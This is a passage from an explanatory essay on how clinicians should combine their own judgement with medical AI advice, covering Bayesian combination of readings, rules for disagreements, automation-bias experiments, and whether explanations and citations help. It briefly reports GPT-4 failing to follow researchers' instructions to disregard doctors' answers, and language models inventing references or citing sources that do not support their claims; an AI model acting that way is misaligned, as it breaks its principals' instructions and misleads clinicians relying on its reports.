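A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by 9 for the flag and by ¼ for her reading gives odds of 0.5625, which is a probability of 36 per cent. The flag alone would have given 69 per cent, and her reading alone 6 per cent. The table shows what would happen among 1,000 such patients.

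| AI | Doctor | With cancer | Without cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 144 | 16 | 90% |
| Positive | Negative | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Negative | Positive | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Negative | Negative | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |

These numbers are a counterexample to the track-record argument. The doctor diagnoses 900 patients correctly if she always follows the software, and 928 if she concludes that a patient has cancer only when the two readings together make it more likely than not. Combining the readings works better than following the software because her own reading contains information that the software's does not.

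But being right more often is not always better for patients. If she reported cancer only when its probability was above 50 per cent, she would miss 56 cancers and raise 16 false alarms, whereas the software alone would miss 20 and raise 80. Since a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, she should not report the man's scan as clear just because cancer is less likely than not. A 36 per cent chance is too high to ignore but too low to justify removing part of his lung, so she should arrange further tests instead of adopting the software's answer or keeping her own.

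Averaging 69 and 6 per cent would bring her close to the same answer, 36 per cent, but only by coincidence. If she had also thought the spot was cancer, her reading alone would have given 50 per cent and the flag alone 69 per cent. The average of those is about 60 per cent, but two independent positive readings justify 90 per cent. An average can never exceed the higher of the two estimates, whereas agreement between independent sources should raise her estimate above both.

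All these figures assume independence, which is doubtful when the doctor and the software examine the same image. A vessel that happens to look round in one slice could mislead both. In the extreme case, her reading adds nothing to the software's. Suppose she agrees with the software on 87.5 per cent of patients, and is equally likely to agree whether or not the patient has cancer. Her sensitivity and specificity would still be 80 per cent, so her own record would not reveal the problem. But the chance of cancer after a flag would be 69 per cent whether she agreed with it or not. Preemptionism would then give the right answer, because her disagreement would not be evidence about the patient.

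Pozzi and colleagues suggest that a clinician and an AI count as independent sources if they track different indicators. A doctor who has examined the man and heard about his winter pneumonia has some evidence that is not in the image, so her judgement probably falls somewhere between the two extremes. A hospital could estimate where by checking past flags with known outcomes. If cancer was much rarer among flagged patients whose scans the doctors had read as clear than among the other flagged patients, the doctors' readings added information.

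### When they agree and are both wrong

Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a clinician and an AI agree and are both wrong. They consider it particularly dangerous in medicine because it strengthens the clinician's belief that she is making the right decision. She may also accept the output without questioning it, simply because it matches what she already wanted to do.

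How often this happens depends heavily on whether the doctor and the software make the same mistakes. In the example, the software is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 patients. If the doctor's errors are independent, she gives the same wrong answer for 20 of those patients. If her reading adds nothing to the software's, she does so for about 88. Neither her accuracy nor the software's changes between the two cases, and the only visible difference is that they agree more often when her reading adds nothing. A hospital that took frequent agreement as a sign that the system was working well would therefore be mistaken.

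If the doctor's reading adds nothing to the AI's, two positive readings still mean a 69 per cent chance of cancer, rather than the 90 per cent they would mean if the readings were independent. If she wrongly assumes independence, she will think that about one in ten of the patients they both consider positive is free of cancer, when the true figure is about three in ten. She might then send some of them for surgery that she would otherwise have delayed until after a biopsy.

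### Three rules for disagreements

Most writers on medical AI look for a rule that a clinician could follow without such calculations. Pozzi and colleagues sort the proposals into deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking another doctor.

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that practitioners have an epistemic obligation to align their verdicts with those of a superior AI system. They do not welcome this, because they think it would violate the central principles of patient-centred medicine. On their view, departing from the AI's verdict needs an excuse, which a clinician's practical know-how may sometimes provide. Grote and Berens defend a milder version. In their example, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. They think deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since several experts' opinions probably went into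 training and validating it, but that it is hard to say how much weight its answer deserves without knowing how it works.

The case for letting the clinician overrule the AI is that she can catch its errors and that everyone knows who is responsible. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association make similar demands. If the clinician overruled the AI in every disagreement, the hospital would have no reason to buy it, but as Pozzi and colleagues note, these documents do not say when she should overrule it.

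A clinician may yield to an AI because yielding is safer for her, even if she has good reason to think she is right. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the specialist has to reassure the patient, document why there was no biopsy, and risk legal liability if the tool turns out to be right.

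The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor should give an opinion whenever an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can give each other reasons and share responsibility for the decision, which a doctor and an AI cannot do.

The CT example shows roughly what each rule would achieve. Suppose the second doctor is as accurate as the first, makes her mistakes independently, and decides whenever the first doctor and the software disagree.

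| Rule, per 1,000 patients | Right | Cancers missed | False alarms | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 900 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Always follow the first doctor | 800 | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 928 | 14 | 58 | 260 |

Asking a second doctor does best here, but it requires one extra reading for about every four patients. Its advantage also depends on independence. If the first doctor's reading adds nothing to the software's, this rule is right for about 888 patients, fewer than if she had always followed the software. Most of the remaining errors would then be false confirmations, which the rule cannot catch because it calls for a second opinion only after a disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues object to this one-sidedness. They argue that, before anyone knows who is right, there is no good reason to demand a justification only when doctor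 and AI disagree.

A hospital could address the objection by also sending a second doctor a random sample of cases in which the AI and the clinician agreed. She would have to review the cases without knowing the two earlier answers, because otherwise she might agree with them too easily.

### A patient with a small clot

Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on an invented patient of 75 who arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in a lung artery. Without treatment, up to 30 per cent of patients with an acute embolism may die. The standard treatment is a blood thinner, which stops clots from growing but can cause bleeding, and this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. The clot is small and in a small artery. Studies suggest that such clots do not always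 need treatment, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

In a fictional case, a hospital has routinely used a system called PE-TER for over five years, and it performs about as well as clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinner for a patient, but Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, wants to give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

Pozzi and colleagues reject deference here because Dr Parker has information that PE-TER lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and otherwise healthy, which is the wrong reference class for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Lange's fourth exception would already allow Dr Parker to decline to defer for that reason, so the case counts only against deferring without exceptions.

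If Dr Parker overrules PE-TER, she may ignore a danger she has underestimated. A second opinion takes time, and treatment for an embolism has to start promptly to be effective. The second doctor might also recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and then Dr Parker would have to choose among three recommendations.

Pozzi and colleagues prefer to ask where the disagreement comes from. Dr Parker's and PE-TER's recommendations may rest on different evidence, on different weightings of the same evidence, such as how serious the earlier bleeding was, or on different priorities among the dangers. The cautious choice is a full dose for someone who mainly fears the clot and no drug for someone who mainly fears a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues describe a solution in which Dr Parker reconsiders and gives a short course of blood thinner, which carries a lower risk of bleeding.

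A short course might be the best treatment, but not because it lies between the two recommendations. It could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding without protecting them enough against the clot. Other decisions, such as whether to remove a lobe of the lung, have no midpoint. Dr Parker should choose the short course only if, after taking PE-TER's recommendation into account, she thinks it offers this patient the best balance of risks.

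Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement, because the sources of disagreement are too varied. They say the right response depends on the context, the patient's condition, and the physician's knowledge and confidence. They complain that the rules on overruling do not tell a clinician what to do, but the same complaint applies to their conclusion. Their distinctions between sources of disagreement are more useful, because each one suggests a next step. If PE-TER lacks part of the record, Dr Parker can discount its advice or enter the missing facts and run it again. If the dispute is about how likely a bleed is, she can look for studies of similar patients. If it is about which danger matters more, she can ask the patient.

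Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe another invented case, of a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends an outpatient appointment, while the AI gives a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Sending home someone who is having a heart attack is far worse than admitting someone with indigestion, so the doctor can reasonably follow the AI's advice even if she still thinks the gut is the more likely cause. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether she should tell the patient about the disagreement. If the choice depends on which risks the patient would accept, the patient needs to know at least that either cause is a serious possibility.

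### How radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own

Treating an AI's answer as one piece of evidence is better than deferring to it only if clinicians can combine it properly with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients.

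The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers created four conditions by varying whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimates, both, or neither. The AI was CheXpert, a system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays to give the probability of various abnormalities from the image alone. For each abnormality, the radiologists stated how likely they thought it was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

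On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by about 18 per cent, but they did not become significantly more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy, bringing their answers about 4 per cent closer to the specialists'.

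In the average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent, and made performance worse when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and hurt the performance of those who had been highly confident that nothing was there. More evidence cannot make someone who combines it perfectly do worse on average, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment.

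Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers and identified two mistakes. One was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. A weight of 1 means using a piece of evidence at full strength. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's estimate 0.26. At that weight, a flag that should multiply the odds of cancer by 9 multiplies them by less than 2. If the CT doctor combined the flag with her own reading in this way, she would put the chance of cancer at about 13 per cent instead of 36, and might well report the scan as clear.

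The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose an abnormality appears on 10 per cent of X-rays. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises her estimate of the chance of the abnormality to 50 per cent, while the AI's estimate is 30 per cent. If the AI is more accurate and has analysed the same shadow, she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will raise hers further, because 30 per cent is higher than 10 per cent. The researchers calculated that treating the two estimates as independent would have moved the radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of their assessments.

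Only the second mistake can explain why the AI sometimes made them worse, because a radiologist who merely gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically separates two effects of overlapping evidence. Even a perfect reasoner learns less from an AI whose evidence overlaps with hers, and someone who ignores the overlap also counts the shared evidence twice.

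These results restore some support for the track-record argument. Weighing all the evidence is better in principle, but most of these radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. They did better than the AI on the X-rays where it was uncertain, however, so copying it every time would not have been best either. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists kept making these mistakes. In most cases, either the AI or a radiologist should decide alone. Even when a missed abnormality was counted as very harmful, radiologists were needed for only about half of the cases, and they should read most of those without seeing the AI's estimate.

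This evidence does not yet justify reorganising a radiology department. "Accurate" here means agreeing with five specialists, who can be wrong, and the main results concern two broad types of abnormality. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, but they had not had months of practice with it or learned which of their answers were wrong. Still, about 48 per cent of them improved with the AI. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, though the software also decided how many radiologists read each image. Other experiments have found clinicians giving AI too much weight instead of too little, a mistake known as automation bias.

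A hospital could also have the radiologist record her own probability before seeing the AI's, then combine the two with a formula based on past cases. When Agarwal and colleagues did this with their data, the combined estimate was more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent. They warn that radiologists might change what they report once they know that a formula will use it. A doctor who is convinced that a spot is a vessel, and expects the formula to give the AI's flag more weight than she would, could enter 1 per cent when she believes the probability is 6.

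## Can clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, and do explanations help?

The radiologists who gave CheXpert's estimates too little weight must have disregarded some good advice. In other experiments, clinicians have accepted bad advice. A doctor who could tell which of an AI's answers were right would avoid both mistakes, and whether she was inclined to trust AI would hardly matter.

### Two rates instead of one

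Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether doctors can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A trusting doctor follows 90 per cent of both its right and wrong answers, while a sceptical doctor follows 70 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Both doctors get 74 questions right, but only the sceptical one follows right answers more often than wrong ones.

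| | Trusting doctor | Sceptical doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 74 |
| Correct decisions if the AI gets only 50 right | 50 | 80 |

The two doctors are equally accurate, but the trusting one cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Nobody would notice until the AI got worse, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner. The general formula for yes-or-no questions is

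accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r is how often the doctor follows right answers, and w is how often she follows wrong ones.

Both doctors would have done better by copying the AI, which got 80 right. To beat it, a doctor has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, and this gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 950 times in 1,000 and she rejects 4 per cent of the right answers, she loses 38. She then has to catch more than 38 of the 50 wrong answers, or over three quarters of them, to do better than the AI.

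Researchers usually call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading people by outcomes they could not have foreseen. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time, an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time, and the person has no idea about the case in front of her. She should follow the AI, even if it turns out to be wrong in this case. Fok and Weld would judge her by whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right.

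Their objection matches the earlier distinction between a justified belief and a true one. A doctor who follows wrong advice has failed to detect an error, which is bad for the patient, but she may not have reasoned badly. Automation bias is a more specific failing, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that the advice is wrong.

An experiment cannot measure whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong, or whether explanations help them do so, if the advice is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so anything that made clinicians agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

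### Mammograms with planted errors

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in medical imaging is an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

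| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating. Even the most experienced got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Some of the errors may reflect difficult images, since the figures don't show how many the radiologists would have got wrong without a suggestion. The radiologists also gave the wrong rating about one time in five when the suggestion was right, which is under-reliance.

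An AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The readers had apparently treated the lack of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had filled the test set with AI errors.

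People may be no more gullible towards machines than towards each other. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

### Wrong advice for doctors trained to question it

Doctors who use a language model can read its reasons for a diagnosis, and they can learn beforehand how such models fail. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial testing whether doctors with that training still follow wrong advice. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

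The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three vignettes. Nobody had to look at the recommendations, but about 70 per cent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

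Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the answers on the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with advice altered to include errors. The doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with altered advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had three vignettes with unaltered advice. If doctors in that group did as well on those three as the other group did, their top diagnosis was correct in only about 62 per cent of the vignettes with planted errors. They still got most of these right, but some of them never looked at the advice.

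All the participants had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether it helped, as Sánchez points out. It shows only that the course was not enough. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may exist because the second group lacked three pieces of good advice, rather than because bad advice led them to drop a diagnosis they would have made alone.

Other experiments that included a comparison without AI suggest that bad advice makes clinicians' decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct recommendations greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect ones made their decisions less accurate than with no AI.

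### The 70-physician trial

Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice that is mostly right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through vignettes with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors who had the model must have failed either to get its best answers or to use them. Sánchez lists explanations that the researchers proposed but did not test, including badly worded questions and doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

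*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same vignettes and scoring to test whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. The researchers wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it. Seventy American doctors took part, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's opinion first and 43 to write down their own answers before seeing it.

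| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75 per cent is the average for the first answers from the 43 doctors in the second-opinion group, who had used sources such as PubMed and Google but had not yet seen the AI's opinion. The rise from 75 to 82 per cent is therefore a before-and-after comparison in the same doctors, and some of it may have come from looking at the case again. The comparison of 85 with 75 per cent is between randomised groups, so it does not have this problem.

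The AI's advice also did some harm when nobody had planted errors in it. Everett and colleagues separately analysed the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient. After doctors in the second-opinion group saw the AI's opinion, this part of the score rose in 52 of their 146 cases and fell in 12. In both groups, at least 96 per cent of doctors said the recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses, so this confidence would not have helped them find the 12 cases.

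The overall difference between doctors who saw the AI's advice first and those who saw it second could be due to chance, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Because the AI outscored doctors working alone, anything that pulled doctors towards its answers would have raised their scores, just as it would have lowered them if the AI had been worse than the doctors. The higher scores therefore don't show that seeing the AI first makes doctors better judges of its advice.

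The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first, and 48 per cent of the time when the doctor entered hers first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but evidently it did not always do so. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may mistake this for independent confirmation. She can avoid this by writing down her answer and not showing it to the model until the model has given its own.

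### What an explanation shows

Many developers hope explanations will help doctors reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones. The common kinds of explanation show quite different things, as in the case of the man with a spot in his left lung.

| Explanation | What it shows | What the CT doctor still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which parts of the image most affected the answer | Whether the highlighted spot is a nodule or a vessel |
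| Feature list | How much each fact, such as age or smoking, raised or lowered a risk score | Whether these facts deserve that much weight for this man |
| Written rationale | An argument for the answer in ordinary language | Whether its claims are true, unless she can see for herself |
| Citation | A document that is supposed to support a claim | Whether it exists, supports the claim and applies to this man |

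Heat maps and feature lists are usually post hoc explanations. Sánchez notes that a small change to the input can change such an explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. But even a perfect account of how the software reached its answer might not help the doctor decide whether the answer is right.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They use the example of an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. If it says only "yes", she has to believe it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall, without having to search for a route. Many mathematical problems also have solutions that may take an enormous number of steps to find but only a few to check.

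If explanations let a person see at once when an AI is right, she can do better with it than either would alone, even if the AI is usually wrong. Suppose she classifies 80 per cent of images correctly and the AI classifies 10 per cent correctly. If she accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the rest herself with her usual accuracy, she gets 82 per cent right.

Few medical explanations let a doctor check the answer the way the path through the maze does. A heat map over a spot in the lung shows which part of the image influenced the software's diagnosis, but the doctor was already examining that spot. Fok and Weld concede that an explanation can expose an obvious fault, for example if the software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. That would be an undercutting defeater for the diagnosis. They think such cases are rare, because software often makes mistakes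 for plausible reasons. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects the explanation still has to work out the answer herself.

A check may be able to confirm one answer but not its opposite. If a path through the maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have another path that does not. Likewise, if a language model's answer is that two drugs interact dangerously, and it quotes the warning from an official leaflet, a doctor can confirm this in a minute. But no single quotation can establish that two drugs do not interact.

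To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 21 tests, the explanations did not allow people to verify the AI's answers, and people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three others, people with the AI did outperform both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification, and people with the AI outperformed both.

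This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results were public. Sepsis treatment was the only clearly medical task among the 29. Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on what the user knows, since an eye specialist can confirm a finding in a retinal photograph that a family doctor cannot.

### Heat maps and biased predictions

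Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations based on a patient's images protect clinicians from a biased AI system. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

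The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with working without AI, when they saw the standard AI's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from an AI that the researchers had made systematically biased, and explanations did not significantly reduce this harm. By these figures, clinicians would be more accurate without AI if more than about 28 per cent of the predictions they saw came from the biased system.

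This result is what one would expect if Fok and Weld's argument is right. A clinician might have learned from an image-based explanation that the AI was using an irrelevant part of an X-ray, but could not have learned from it whether the patient had pneumonia.

Explanations also seem to add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so even that small gain might have come from seeing the scans again.

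### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

The best evidence that explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist received 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with at least one scan per case. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

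Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains in the other two groups were 5.0 and 2.5 points, and either could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's, depending on whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When the AI gave a list of diagnoses, they counted only its first choice.

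| | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed: right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed: right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed: wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether it was right. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list of diagnoses, but hardly at all when it is compared with a single diagnosis given without explanation. Radiologists followed about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice to follow.

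The reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. But it had no significant advantage among the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for those who saw only the diagnosis and 95.8 per cent for those who saw the list.

The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning was wrong than when it was right. Mistakes in the reasoning should have made them hesitate if they were using it to check the diagnosis, so they were probably judging the diagnosis mainly against the scan and the description of the patient.

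The list may have done harm because five options look like a complete set, which discourages looking for a sixth. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in the list format and only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the groups were not responding to the same mistakes. Some of the difference between 80 and 30 per cent may reflect which cases GPT-4 got wrong.

Still, it is encouraging that radiologists in the groups with a single diagnosis followed right advice far more often than wrong advice, so they could usually tell the two apart, with or without an explanation. They could see the images and had years of training in reading them. However, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

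A model's reasoning is less likely to help doctors who have little knowledge to check it against. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave physicians a biased answer about a rare blood disease, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for one odds ratio of about 7 to nearly 7,000.

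A convincing explanation for a wrong answer could make matters worse. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses research on medical students that uses the term "plausibility trap" for the effect of convincing misinformation.

### Do the citations support the answer?

Of the explanations an AI system can give, a citation comes closest to letting a doctor verify the answer, because the doctor can open the document and see whether it contains the claim. In a similar example from Fok and Weld, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia shows where Einstein was born. But medical citations can fail in several ways.

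*The Verification Gap* describes language models inventing references with a convincing format, authors and journal. Systems that search a collection of real documents before answering are less likely to do this, but a real article they cite may not support the sentence it is attached to.

In 2025 Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues published a large test of this second problem in *Nature Communications*. They asked several language models common medical questions and used another model to check whether the cited sources supported each statement. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30 per cent of its individual statements lacked support. Newer models may well do better. An unsupported statement can also be true, so a doctor who finds that a citation doesn't support a claim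 still doesn't know whether the claim is false.

A source may also support the statement but not apply to the patient. One of the four citations on blood thinners and failing kidneys might report the correct dose for patients with healthy kidneys. The doctor would notice this only by reading the section on who took part in the study.

An answer can contain an unsupported claim even when each of its citations is probably sound. If an answer has four citations, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting its claim, all four will do so only 66 per cent of the time. It would be sensible for a clinician to check the citation for the drug's dose first, since a dosing error could cause a bleed, and skip the one on how the drug works.

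### Judging first, stated uncertainty and abstention

Another approach is to change when and how the AI gives its advice. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cognitive forcing methods make people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring a doctor to commit to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's.

People also anchor on their own answers, so forming a judgement first can make them less responsive to good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy but suggestions that came after doctors had formed hypotheses barely helped. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors who had written down their own answers first still improved by 14.9 percentage points on the final diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's. Judging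 first therefore seems a reasonable default when the AI's reliability is uncertain, but it may lead doctors to reject some good advice from a system that is clearly better than they are.

Telling doctors how likely each answer is to be right can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green signal, averaged from three language models of different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

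This is good evidence that doctors will use a warning if they get one, but weaker evidence that the warning would work on a model's own mistakes. The researchers put the errors into the recommendations by hand, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, perhaps because a common belief in its training data is false, other models may make the same mistake and rate it green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which helped.

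A system can also abstain, giving no answer when it is too uncertain. Suppose it would get 85 of 100 cases right. If it abstains on 20 cases, 10 of which it would have got wrong, 75 of its remaining 80 answers are right, or 94 per cent. If it abstained on 20 cases at random, the figure would stay at about 85 per cent. Abstention therefore helps only if the system tends to be more uncertain about the cases it would get wrong, and only if someone else can deal with the cases it leaves.

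Withholding uncertain answers may help, since uncertain predictions were the ones that made the radiologists worse at reading chest X-rays. But the system must make clear when it has withheld an answer. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing. If the CT software leaves a spot unmarked because its prediction is uncertain, the doctor may think the software has classified the spot as harmless.

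### What checking costs

Reading an AI's answer does not seem to add much time by itself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues spent an average of 519 seconds on each case with the language model and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Forming a separate judgement first can take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI first took 631 seconds per case and those who saw it second took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the second figure rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was statistically significant. Over 20 patients, that would add about half an hour to a doctor's day.

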